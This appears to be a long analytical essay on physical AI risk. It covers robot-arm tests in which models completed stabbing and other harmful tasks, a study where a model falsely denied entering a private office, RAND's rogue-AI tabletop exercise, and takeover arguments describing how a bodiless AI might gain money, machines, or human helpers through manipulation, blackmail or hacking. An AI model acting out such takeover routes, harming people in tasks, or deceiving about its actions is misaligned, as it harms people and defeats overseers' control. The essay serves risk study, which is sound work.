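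A dull controller may also fail to recognise that an instruction is dangerous. Robocurve's RoboHarm test asked three models to carry out five dangerous tasks with real robot arms, including stabbing a baby doll. Each model received each request 20 times. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* gives these totals out of 100:

| Model | Safety refusals | Harmful tasks completed |
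|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 |

MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model built for robots, is the narrowest of the three. It did the least harm, which appears to support RAND, but it has no way to refuse in words and failed most of the time. Robocurve's report says the model's low completion rate "reflects capability, not safety", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. A better-trained narrow model might have completed many more tasks without refusing any.

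The more general models also provided little protection. Claude refused only requests that concerned the doll, and none of the other 80. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that, in an earlier study of language models for robots, every model approved at least one command that could result in serious harm. Greater intelligence enables a robot to recognise danger, but developers still have to train it to act on what it recognises.

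Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a similar problem in December 2026, when they gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written questions and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected it had. A less intelligent controller might well make mistakes like Haiku's more often, but it would probably be less able to hide what it had done. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rates do not apply to robots in ordinary use.

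A ban on AGI inside the robot would also fail to cover control by an AI running elsewhere. In the Artificial Analysis test, a narrow controller kept the humanoid balanced while a general-purpose model directed its actions. The ban could allow the narrow controller and so fail to prevent this combination. RAND proposes a separate rule that would stop robots from receiving wireless signals from unauthorised sources. This could stop a hijacker who has no authorisation, but not one who has stolen the owner's access, or a general-purpose model that the owner has authorised to operate the robot.

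An AI that needs a person to act for it in the physical world faces some, though unreliable, protection against causing harm. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told someone to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. The truck did not arrive, and the person gave up and went home. An AI with a robot body might not need a person to carry out its instructions.

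The proposal now means giving up more capability, because general-purpose models have improved. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection task, at about $5 an attempt, while conventional control software succeeded in 30%. The test compared Astra with older software, not the best narrow AI, but results like this give companies a reason to use general models. Lawmakers would also need a definition of AGI that manufacturers could not easily evade, and experts don't agree on one.

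Narrow AI is therefore most useful against hijacking in a robot with limited strength, few functions and tightly controlled communications. In a heavy vehicle, it limits the range of actions a hijacker can take more than it limits the damage each action can do.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also examined what the US government might do if attackers had already taken over many machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The exercise takes about two hours and requires no preparation.

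The first turn opens after a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through machinery worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

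Twenty-six deaths alone would not meet California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The scenario gets much worse in its second turn, when the attack keeps spreading and threatens essential services.

The four groups had 50 places. Current or former senior officials filled seven, current or former government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while eleven of the twelve people in the third were analysts.

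Every group wanted to shut down the machines that might be compromised but questioned whether the government could do it. The groups did not know which machines were most vulnerable or how to stop those without stopping the rest. Shutting down every machine would itself have been a disaster, because the affected systems included water and power. Private companies own and operate most of the machines, and many robots come from abroad, so officials would have needed cooperation from firms in several countries within hours or days. Some participants thought shutdown switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since a compromised robot might ignore a software command.

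The participants also could not tell who had attacked them, and their best response depended on who it was. If China was responsible, they favoured forceful measures to stop it from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both at once. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

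By the second turn, all the groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but had no clear way to do it. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Participants in one exercise pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks they needed to coordinate a response. Others disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, since people might also destroy equipment needed for recovery.

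Smith and colleagues present the exercise as a way to discover what information and tools people look for when a problem is new. It cannot show how likely such an attack is, or whether anyone could carry it out, because the designers decided in advance that the attack would succeed and that 26 people would die. They also combined robots with water and power systems, so the exercise does not show how much the robots added to the danger.

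It provides better evidence on that narrower subject. All four groups asked for a way to shut down selected machines, despite their different backgrounds, which suggests that the need is real and not just one expert's concern. It is weaker evidence that no such capability exists, because two thirds of the participants were analysts, none of them had time to investigate, and an agency or company might have had a plan they did not know about.

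Vermeer and colleagues propose the kind of device the participants wanted, a wireless receiver that puts a robot into a safe shutdown mode. The receiver would need to be very secure, because an attacker who could send a false shutdown signal might stop thousands of vehicles in traffic. Cutting the power can also be dangerous, especially for a drone in flight. They therefore suggest that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe place to await repair. To do that, the robot must be intelligent enough to recognise people, and its software must keep working after the attack.

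## Capable AIs that start without bodies

Robot Insurgency begins after rogue AI agents have taken over machines around the world, so it does not have to explain how software that started with an internet connection and no machinery of its own could get that far. Among writers who have tried to explain it, some argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way to get machines. Others think AIs no smarter than people could do it if there were enough of them.

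### How intelligence might obtain physical means

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's possible future to the present position of gorillas, whose fate depends more on people than on gorillas. People gained this power over gorillas through intelligence rather than strength, so an AI far more intelligent than people might gain similar power over them.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, lists six abilities he thinks would help an AI take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, earning money and improving its own intelligence. He calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. None of the six is physical, but an AI could use most of them to gain the use of machines, by buying them, taking over existing ones,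 designing new ones or persuading people to operate them.

In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that helps improve itself. The system then takes over most of that work and becomes far more capable. It prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and finally acts openly. It needs little physical power until the last stage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, compares an AI without a body to crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison. Such an AI could get people's help by paying, tricking, blackmailing or asking them, and it could take control of robots. A superintelligent one might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory.

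The argument depends on several claims, each of which could be false:

| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The AI can reach people or networks beyond its owner's computers | The owner restricts its connections or notices unusual activity |
| It can get money | Its earnings go to its owner, or businesses refuse to deal with it |
| It can get people to act for it | They refuse, report it or do the job badly |
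| It can take over machines through their software | The useful ones have good defences or need human operators |
| It can invent technology that gives it a decisive advantage | The technology is impossible or takes years of experiments |
| Nobody stops it before it is strong enough | Its purchases, helpers or experiments attract attention |

The four claims in the middle are partly alternatives, since an AI with enough money might not need to break into anything. If each of the four has an independent 30% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But the first and last claims must also be true for any route to work. If each of those has an independent 50% chance, the overall chance falls to about 19%. These numbers are invented, and the chances are probably not independent, because a single discovery could block every route at once. The example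 still illustrates why restricting an AI's connections and monitoring what it does may protect people better than blocking any one route.

There is some evidence that software can get people to act. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, large numbers of users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to organise them. In another case mentioned in the supplement, a language model's output brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. The people in these cases only wrote a complaint or gave up an evening. Getting somebody to do secret, costly or criminal work for months is a much larger step. In the Gemini lawsuit, the person went home when the truck did not arrive.

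### Whether intelligence brings power

*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) questioned the first step of Bostrom's argument. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that brains had grown enormously before humans appeared without any comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to compare to people as people compare to mice, but Davis asked whether the relationship might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse, but it does not control what mice do.

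MIRI's 2015 reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, argues mainly from speed. Electronic hardware could in principle run at least a million times faster than a brain, so a group of AI scientists running at that speed could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. Davis had objected that running faster only saves time, but the reply argues that saving that much time is what would make the AI dangerous. It adds that somebody sent a thousand years into the past, with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, might come to dominate the world.

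That comparison assumes part of what it needs to prove, because the time traveller brings equipment as well as knowledge. MIRI also concedes that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, building it could take longer than the thinking. If half of a ten-year project is construction and testing, five years of work would remain even if the thinking took no time. One mathematical model simulates this limit.

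Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that human power comes mostly from society. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the world. Bob has inherited the discoveries of millions of people, and he can trade and coordinate with millions more. On this argument, an AI somewhat smarter than one person should not be expected to match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it.

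Grace also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but far from the power to take over the world. One objection is that people are too similar in intelligence for this comparison to tell us much about machines. Grace responds with evidence from chess, where the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between amateur and random play may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. The second estimate is too wide to settle much, and chess is only one skill.

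Grace's point about position in society is stronger. People also gain power through money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty. An AI may have none of these, and the proceeds of its work normally go to its owner. But Grace thinks AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern but sees no reason to call catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

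*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. One such version drops the claim that the first AI to surpass people would win, and says only that AI will keep improving until some system could take over. This works if the level of ability needed for a takeover stays fixed. But that level will rise too, as people learn to control AI better and perhaps get help from other AIs, and nobody knows whether it will rise faster than AI's abilities.

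### The physical feats in the scenarios

Many scenarios also depend on inventions that may not be possible. *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay on José Luis Ricón's blog Nintil, lists three feats that writers often invoke without much detail: advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement, and the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Ricón suspects that people from mathematics and computing tend to think anything is possible if the laws of physics do not forbid it, while engineers expect practical obstacles that nobody can derive from those laws. Freitas's work on microscopic replicators shows why the details need checking. When he included waste heat, his estimate for one process rose from the three hours implied by simple doubling to many months.

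An AI's ability to predict events may also be limited. Ricón doubts that anything could model the world accurately enough to start a civil war through a long chain of apparently trivial acts, such as throwing cupcakes at a puppy, as some writers imagine. An AI that can beat anyone at Go benefits from fixed rules and complete information, which it would not have in politics.

Ricón nevertheless thinks AI could be extremely dangerous without any of the three feats. The essay assumes that an AI persuades no better than the best human con artist, improves itself only a little and makes no revolutionary discoveries, but still has speed, a perfect memory and superior planning. Ricón compares it to a company the size of Google whose employees can read one another's thoughts, remember whatever they like and think 100 times faster than other people. Given enough time, such a company could threaten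 humanity's existence.

Without nanotechnology, however, the AI would need either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots. Ricón is unsure whether anyone could develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. The AI would also depend heavily on its surroundings. An AI in a data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London might not do much better. Modern society is more vulnerable because so many people and machines take instructions over networks.

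This scenario is easier to believe than one with sudden nanotechnology, but it is slower. Hiring people, leasing buildings and testing robots would give others more opportunities to notice. The essay assumes that the AI has a destructive goal and that safety research has failed, and it does not estimate the chance of success.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also wanted an argument that did not depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He argues that even if no AI is smarter than a person, there might be enough of them to outnumber and outspend humanity.

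His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same computing power to run copies. If training takes C operations and each copy needs r operations per second, the number of copies that could run for a year is

n = C / (r × Y)

where Y is the number of seconds in a year, about 32 million. Karnofsky used figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computation needed for advanced AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. The result is about 300 million copies for a year each, or 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. This is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

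The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more AIs on each one. Karnofsky thought their number could quickly reach billions.

Training in 2026 takes much less computation than he assumed. Most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table shows how the estimate changes with that figure, and with ten times as much computation to run a model, which is roughly Cotra's central estimate.

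| Operations to train | Operations per second for each copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 32,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 3,200 |

With this year's training runs, the estimate falls from the population of a large country to 32,000 copies, about the staff of a large company. It falls because better algorithms let a developer train a capable model with less computation, which leaves less for running copies of it. The comparison has limits, because current models may not yet do everything a remote worker can, and running them may take more or less computation than Karnofsky assumed. A developer can also run more than 32,000 copies by using its other computers or renting more.

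Karnofsky's original ratio also seems high for a model that learns mainly from text. Training on a word takes very roughly as much computation as producing one, so the computation used in a training run could produce about as many words as the model trained on. Even at one word a second, three hundred million years of work comes to about 10¹⁶ words, probably more than all the text on the internet. The model would have to train mostly on something else, such as practice at simulated tasks.

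Ricón points out that memory also limits how many copies of a model can run. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed 350 gigabytes to hold its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Ricón calculates that the 1,024 chips used to train it could hold only about 90 sets of weights, although they could have done enough arithmetic for many thousands of copies. The number of workers would be higher than 90, because one set of weights can handle many separate conversations at once, which is how AI companies serve their customers. Each conversation needs some memory of its own, so the true limit lies somewhere between the two figures. Ricón doesn't think the count matters much, since one fast and capable system could be dangerous enough.

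The most obvious objection to Karnofsky is that people could switch off the computers the AIs run on. He agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe to run, perhaps with human allies. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. We would have good reason to worry about them. The comparison is helpful, but those people would have their own power supply, while the AIs would start on computers that humans own and maintain.

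Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs would coordinate against people, but leaves the reasons for later essays. AIs that belong to rival companies might have no reason to trust each other, and any method that let one AI verify another's intentions would probably help people verify them too. Copies of a single model are more worrying because they might share the same goals without negotiation.

The argument from numbers answers part of Grace's objection. She compares one clever AI with a whole society, but hundreds of millions of AIs would be a society. She herself thinks AIs with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations could probably take over. But her point about ownership still applies, because the AIs would have to divert money and machines from the people who own them, or persuade those people to hand them over.

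### What people can supply

An AI does not need every dangerous ability itself if someone else can provide the missing ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that an AI system could threaten humanity's existence when it combines advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what it could gain from power over people. A person could supply the last two.

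An AI could be extraordinarily good at carrying out tasks but have no long-term plans and little grasp of its situation. Someone who wants power could divide a plan into steps, give the AI each step, decide when to act and hide the operation. Everyone else could lose control of the future just as completely as if the AI had made the plan itself. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small example from before modern AI. It had no goals, and people spent years choosing the target, gathering intelligence and planning the attack.

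An AI that excelled at one task but could not plan would count as a modest system on its own, but not when combined with a person who could plan for it. In drone warfare, pilots and commanders similarly provide the judgement that the machines lack. For an AI without a body, people would instead do the physical work.

An AI directed by people could become dangerous sooner than one that plans its own takeover, because it needs fewer abilities. The danger may also be easier to limit, because one person can direct only so many systems, and people who work together leave messages, payments and other evidence that the police already know how to look for. An AI that did its own planning would not need to communicate with a human director.

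### Minds and hands in late 2026

Bostrom used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to illustrate how a harmless goal could lead to disaster. In his example, an AI seizes the resources of the Earth and then the galaxy to build computers for the proof. Davis replied that nobody should write a program that thinks it may devote all the world's resources to anything, "let alone solving the Riemann hypothesis". On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of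 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that an AI can reach the very top of one intellectual field while having almost no physical power. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided Claude's approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Claude did not take over the world to find the proof, but that does little to refute Bostrom, who imagined a much more powerful system pursuing the same goal without limits.

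Today's most capable AIs are far better at intellectual work than at physical work. In a November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, leading models controlling a simulated humanoid robot seldom managed to put even one dish in a dishwasher. Alt and colleagues write that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands". That slightly overstates the case, since software already controls vehicles and power grids, but it describes most of what general-purpose models do.

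Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check a proof easily and exactly. A robot has to deal with friction, soft objects and things it can't see, and a mistake may break what it is handling. Success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how soon robots will become dexterous. But the fact that AI has succeeded in mathematics before robots have become dexterous does count against the idea that high intelligence brings every other ability almost at once.

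The gap is weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could obtain machines, because researchers gave the models household tasks and did not ask them to earn money or recruit people. An AI that can hire someone to load a dishwasher does not need to know how to load it. Robots could also improve suddenly. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that software limits robots more than hardware does. Robocurve's bottle test supports this for one simple task, since better control software doubled the success rate with the same model. But building more robots takes factories and materials, so the number of robots would grow much more slowly than an AI's skill at using them.

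Caution may slow adoption further. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes an opposing view that people adopt AI decades after its invention where safety is critical. For example, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Hospitals have strong reasons to wait for better evidence, but armies at war are much less patient, as the growth of drone production in Russia and Ukraine shows.

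How soon capable AIs get machines will therefore depend partly on their owners. Davis recommended that only conventional programs, whose behaviour people understand very well, should control things with great physical power, such as nuclear bombs and the power grid. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to let AIs operate robots, vehicles and weapons because AIs that can do this will be very useful. If he is right, many AIs will never have to buy, steal or invent a body, and the delay will depend mostly on how fast people can build the machines and connect AIs to them.

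## A mathematical model of intelligence, knowledge and control

Arguments about whether intelligence brings power have relied heavily on comparisons with gorillas, elephants and Stone Age geniuses. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to settle part of the dispute with a formula and a simulation. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, was replying to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which an AI becomes superintelligent within weeks or less and then invents technology that nobody can resist.

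### The competence circuit

The formula, which Luuk calls the competence circuit, gives a system's impact on the world as

impact = IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, or the actions open to the system. Each is a score from 0 to 1 for a particular goal and period. Knowledge is what the system can find out and use without running experiments or gaining new permissions. Intelligence has a narrower meaning than usual. Suppose two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget each draw up a ranked list of ideas to test. The more intelligent system is the one whose ideas pass more often, with extra weight for those near the top of the list.

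Each term stands for a different way of affecting the world. IKC is discovery, in which a system works out something new and acts on it. KC is following known procedures, such as recipes and checklists, which takes much less intelligence than inventing them. C alone is what a system can do simply because it is connected to something powerful.

Knowledge multiplies intelligence because even a genius depends on earlier discoveries. Archimedes was probably as clever as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity without algebraic notation, calculus and experiments on the speed of light that nobody would carry out for two thousand years. Luuk estimates that if getting from prehistory to relativity took 1,000 steps, Archimedes was at about step 150 and Einstein at step 950.

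The last two terms allow a system of modest intelligence to do great harm. Luuk's example is a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state. Such rulers have caused enormous harm with little understanding of economics, public health or engineering, because they controlled the police, the budget and the officials. The comparison is weakened by the thousands of capable people who carry out a ruler's orders and supply much of the intelligence the ruler lacks. A simple computer wired to launch nuclear missiles would be a clearer example of control without intelligence.

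Some invented scores show how the formula works:

| System | I | K | C | IKC | KC | C alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, with powerful machines | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Brilliant, with almost no control | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Brilliant, with powerful machines | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.52 |

The modest system with powerful machines scores more than eight times as high as the brilliant one without them. But this result depends on the form of the formula, which can be rewritten as C × (1 + K + IK). Doubling control therefore always doubles the total, while raising intelligence from zero to the maximum increases it by at most half. Nobody has measured the weights of the three terms. Luuk accepts this, and describes the sum as an accounting device that is "not meant as a calibrated quantitative law".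 The formula is a reasonable list of the ways a system can have an impact, but its totals are not evidence that control matters more than intelligence.

The formula also has no term for using intelligence to gain more control, for example by persuading somebody to hand over a password. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about this, and Luuk deals with it separately, as one of a chain of conditions.

### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

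According to Luuk, a superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe quickly if all of these conditions held:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already knows enough to cause the catastrophe, or else it has to learn more.
3. If it has to learn more, it does so quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something capable of causing a catastrophe.
5. Its knowledge and control together are enough to carry the catastrophe out.
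6. It quickly uses that ability to do harm.

"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks, not months or years. Luuk mainly disputes the third and fourth conditions. A new drug takes days or weeks to synthesise, weeks or months to test for toxicity and years to take through clinical trials, and a clever idea about the molecule does not make patients' bodies respond any faster. The fourth condition fails if the dangerous equipment has good chokepoints. The paper assumes the sixth condition, so it does not address how likely an AI is to turn against people.

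A modest system can start partway through this chain. It doesn't need to make discoveries if it has a working procedure, or to acquire a dangerous machine if it already controls one. Luuk uses "disaster waiting to happen" for a slightly different case, where a machine capable of catastrophe already exists but the AI still has to get past a narrow authorisation barrier to control it. The six conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They don't cover slow catastrophes, accidents, or most of the ways a modest system might do harm.

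### Deriving the speed-up

How much faster would a more intelligent system make discoveries? In Luuk's model, an agent repeatedly chooses one option to test from a pool, and a share r of the options would be useful. Write b for the agent's intelligence, again from 0 to 1. With probability b, the agent identifies the best useful option and picks it. With probability 1 − b, it picks at random, and a random pick is useful with probability r. The chance of a useful pick is therefore

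p = b + (1 − b)r

If the pool stays the same, the agent needs 1/p tests on average to find something useful. If every test also takes the same time, the more intelligent of two agents is faster by a factor of

M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

where b₁ is the higher intelligence and b₂ the lower. Take b₁ = 0.9, b₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.1. The first agent picks usefully with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the second with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The speed-up is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8 times. As r approaches zero, random picks almost never succeed, and the speed-up approaches b₁/b₂, which is 9.

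| Share of options that are useful | Tests per success, b = 0.9 | Tests per success, b = 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.82 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 5.26 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 1.11 | 9.17 | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 1.11 | 10.00 | 9.0 |

The more intelligent agent needs about one test per success, however hard the problem is. As problems get harder, its advantage grows only because the other agent wastes more time. Luuk sees this as a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeover, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when most ideas are bad, but in the physical world such problems usually require slow experiments. Even an agent that always picked good ideas would have to wait for the results.

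The ceiling of 9 assumes that b is 0.1 for the agent that Luuk calls "regular", but nobody has measured b for human scientists. If the comparison is with an agent that picks almost at random, with b = 0.0009, the same formula allows a speed-up of 1,000.

One experiment has measured something similar. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 20 AI models design experiments for eight AI research problems and had a separate coding agent run them. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could reach the same result with less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

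That is well within Luuk's ceiling, but efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this continued, the best AI model would be ten times as efficient as the experts after another six or seven months. In Luuk's model, even a perfect agent can be at most ten times as efficient as one with b = 0.1. A larger advantage over the experts would mean either that they choose worse than b = 0.1 or that smarter systems gain in some way Luuk's model omits.

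### The simulation

Luuk tested the formula with simulated agents that search among 100 yes-or-no hypotheses. Confirming a useful hypothesis raises an agent's score and may make others that depend on it available to test. Hypotheses also interact, so one that helps in some circumstances may do harm in others. Most scenarios add some hypotheses that never help. Every test takes time, whether or not it succeeds.

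The model was run 100 times for each combination of six scenarios and five levels of intelligence. The main measure was the average time an agent took to make every gain available to it. The table gives the results for two of the five levels.

| Scenario | Known at the start | Duds per real hypothesis | Time per test | Total time, b = 0.1 | Total time, b = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
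| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 10% | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The speed-ups range from 1.8 to 8.9 times, within the ceiling of 9. A perfect agent, with b = 1, needed 902 time units in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one. This gap arises mostly because Luuk set each physical test to take 100 times as long as a digital one. Agents confirmed only about 9 to 12 hypotheses on average in any scenario, and nine necessary physical tests at 100 units each already take 900 units.

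The simulation illustrates how far the setting can outweigh intelligence. An agent that picked almost at random finished the digital search in 814 units, sooner than the perfect agent finished the physical one. If real experiments are a hundred times slower than digital ones, a very stupid program working on a digital problem may finish before a superintelligence running experiments in a laboratory.

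The results give less support to the paper's claim that keeping knowledge from an AI slows it down. Luuk says that even superintelligent agents took longer in the scenarios with little starting knowledge. That is true of three of those scenarios, but in the plain digital scenario the agent with b = 0.9 started with 10% of the knowledge and finished in 10.5 units, sooner than in either scenario where it started with 70%. The scenarios also differ in several other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. When Luuk changed only the starting knowledge, agents with less of it did take longer, but the agents also ended with different scores, and the paper does not give the figures.

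### What the chokepoints did

In two scenarios, Luuk turned ten important hypotheses into chokepoints to represent waiting for somebody's approval. Testing one of these took 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. In the digital setting, this increased the time taken by the agent with b = 0.9 almost fivefold, from 10.5 to 51.5 units, but the time taken by the agent with b = 0.1 increased only 1.6-fold, from 90.3 to 146.

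Luuk concludes that chokepoints hold back intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in proportional terms, because chokepoints are the only thing that slows down an agent that wastes no time. In absolute terms, though, the less intelligent agent lost more time to them, about 56 units compared with 41, and the intelligent agent still finished almost three times as fast.

Real chokepoints could work better or worse than the simulated ones. A chokepoint in the simulation only delays an agent, whereas a person with a physical key can refuse to let it through. But the simulated agents cannot forge an approval, bribe the person who gives it or find another way in, and a superintelligent AI might attempt all three.

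The simulation doesn't straightforwardly support the paper's title either. Reducing intelligence from 0.9 to 0.1 slowed the physical search about ninefold, while adding chokepoints did not quite double the time. In the digital setting, the slowdowns were 8.6-fold and 4.9-fold. Luuk raises this objection and gives three answers. First, if an AI is improving itself within days, nobody can reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly enough for that, limits on control have time to work too. Second, a less intelligent AI is also less useful, so somebody else will probably build a better one. Third, limiting intelligence leaves the KC and C terms unchanged, so an unintelligent system connected to a dangerous machine remains dangerous. The third answer is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

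### What a smarter system might change

The ceiling on the speed-up follows from the definition of intelligence as choice among given options at a fixed cost per test. This is easier to see if the total time is written as

time = n × τ / p

where n is the number of successful tests needed, τ (tau) is the time each test takes and p is the chance of a useful pick. Intelligence affects only p in Luuk's model, and p can never exceed 1. A system that could also reduce n or τ would escape the ceiling. If it needed a third as many tests and each took half as long, it would be six times faster than the model allows.

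A system might reduce n by inventing an option outside the pool, such as a design that makes most of the intermediate steps unnecessary. Luuk treats n as a property of the problem that no agent can change. Today's AI models seem to work mostly with known options. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted in their study, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined existing methods. But none of the human experts' solutions contained a new component either, and each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single AI chip, which left little time to invent one.

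A single experiment could also settle several questions at once. Luuk replies that more informative tests would help only by a constant factor, which the ceiling already covers. This is true of the search, since a perfect agent wastes no tests, but not of the confirmations, because the model requires a separate test for each one. If one experiment could confirm three of nine necessary facts, the total would fall from nine tests to seven.

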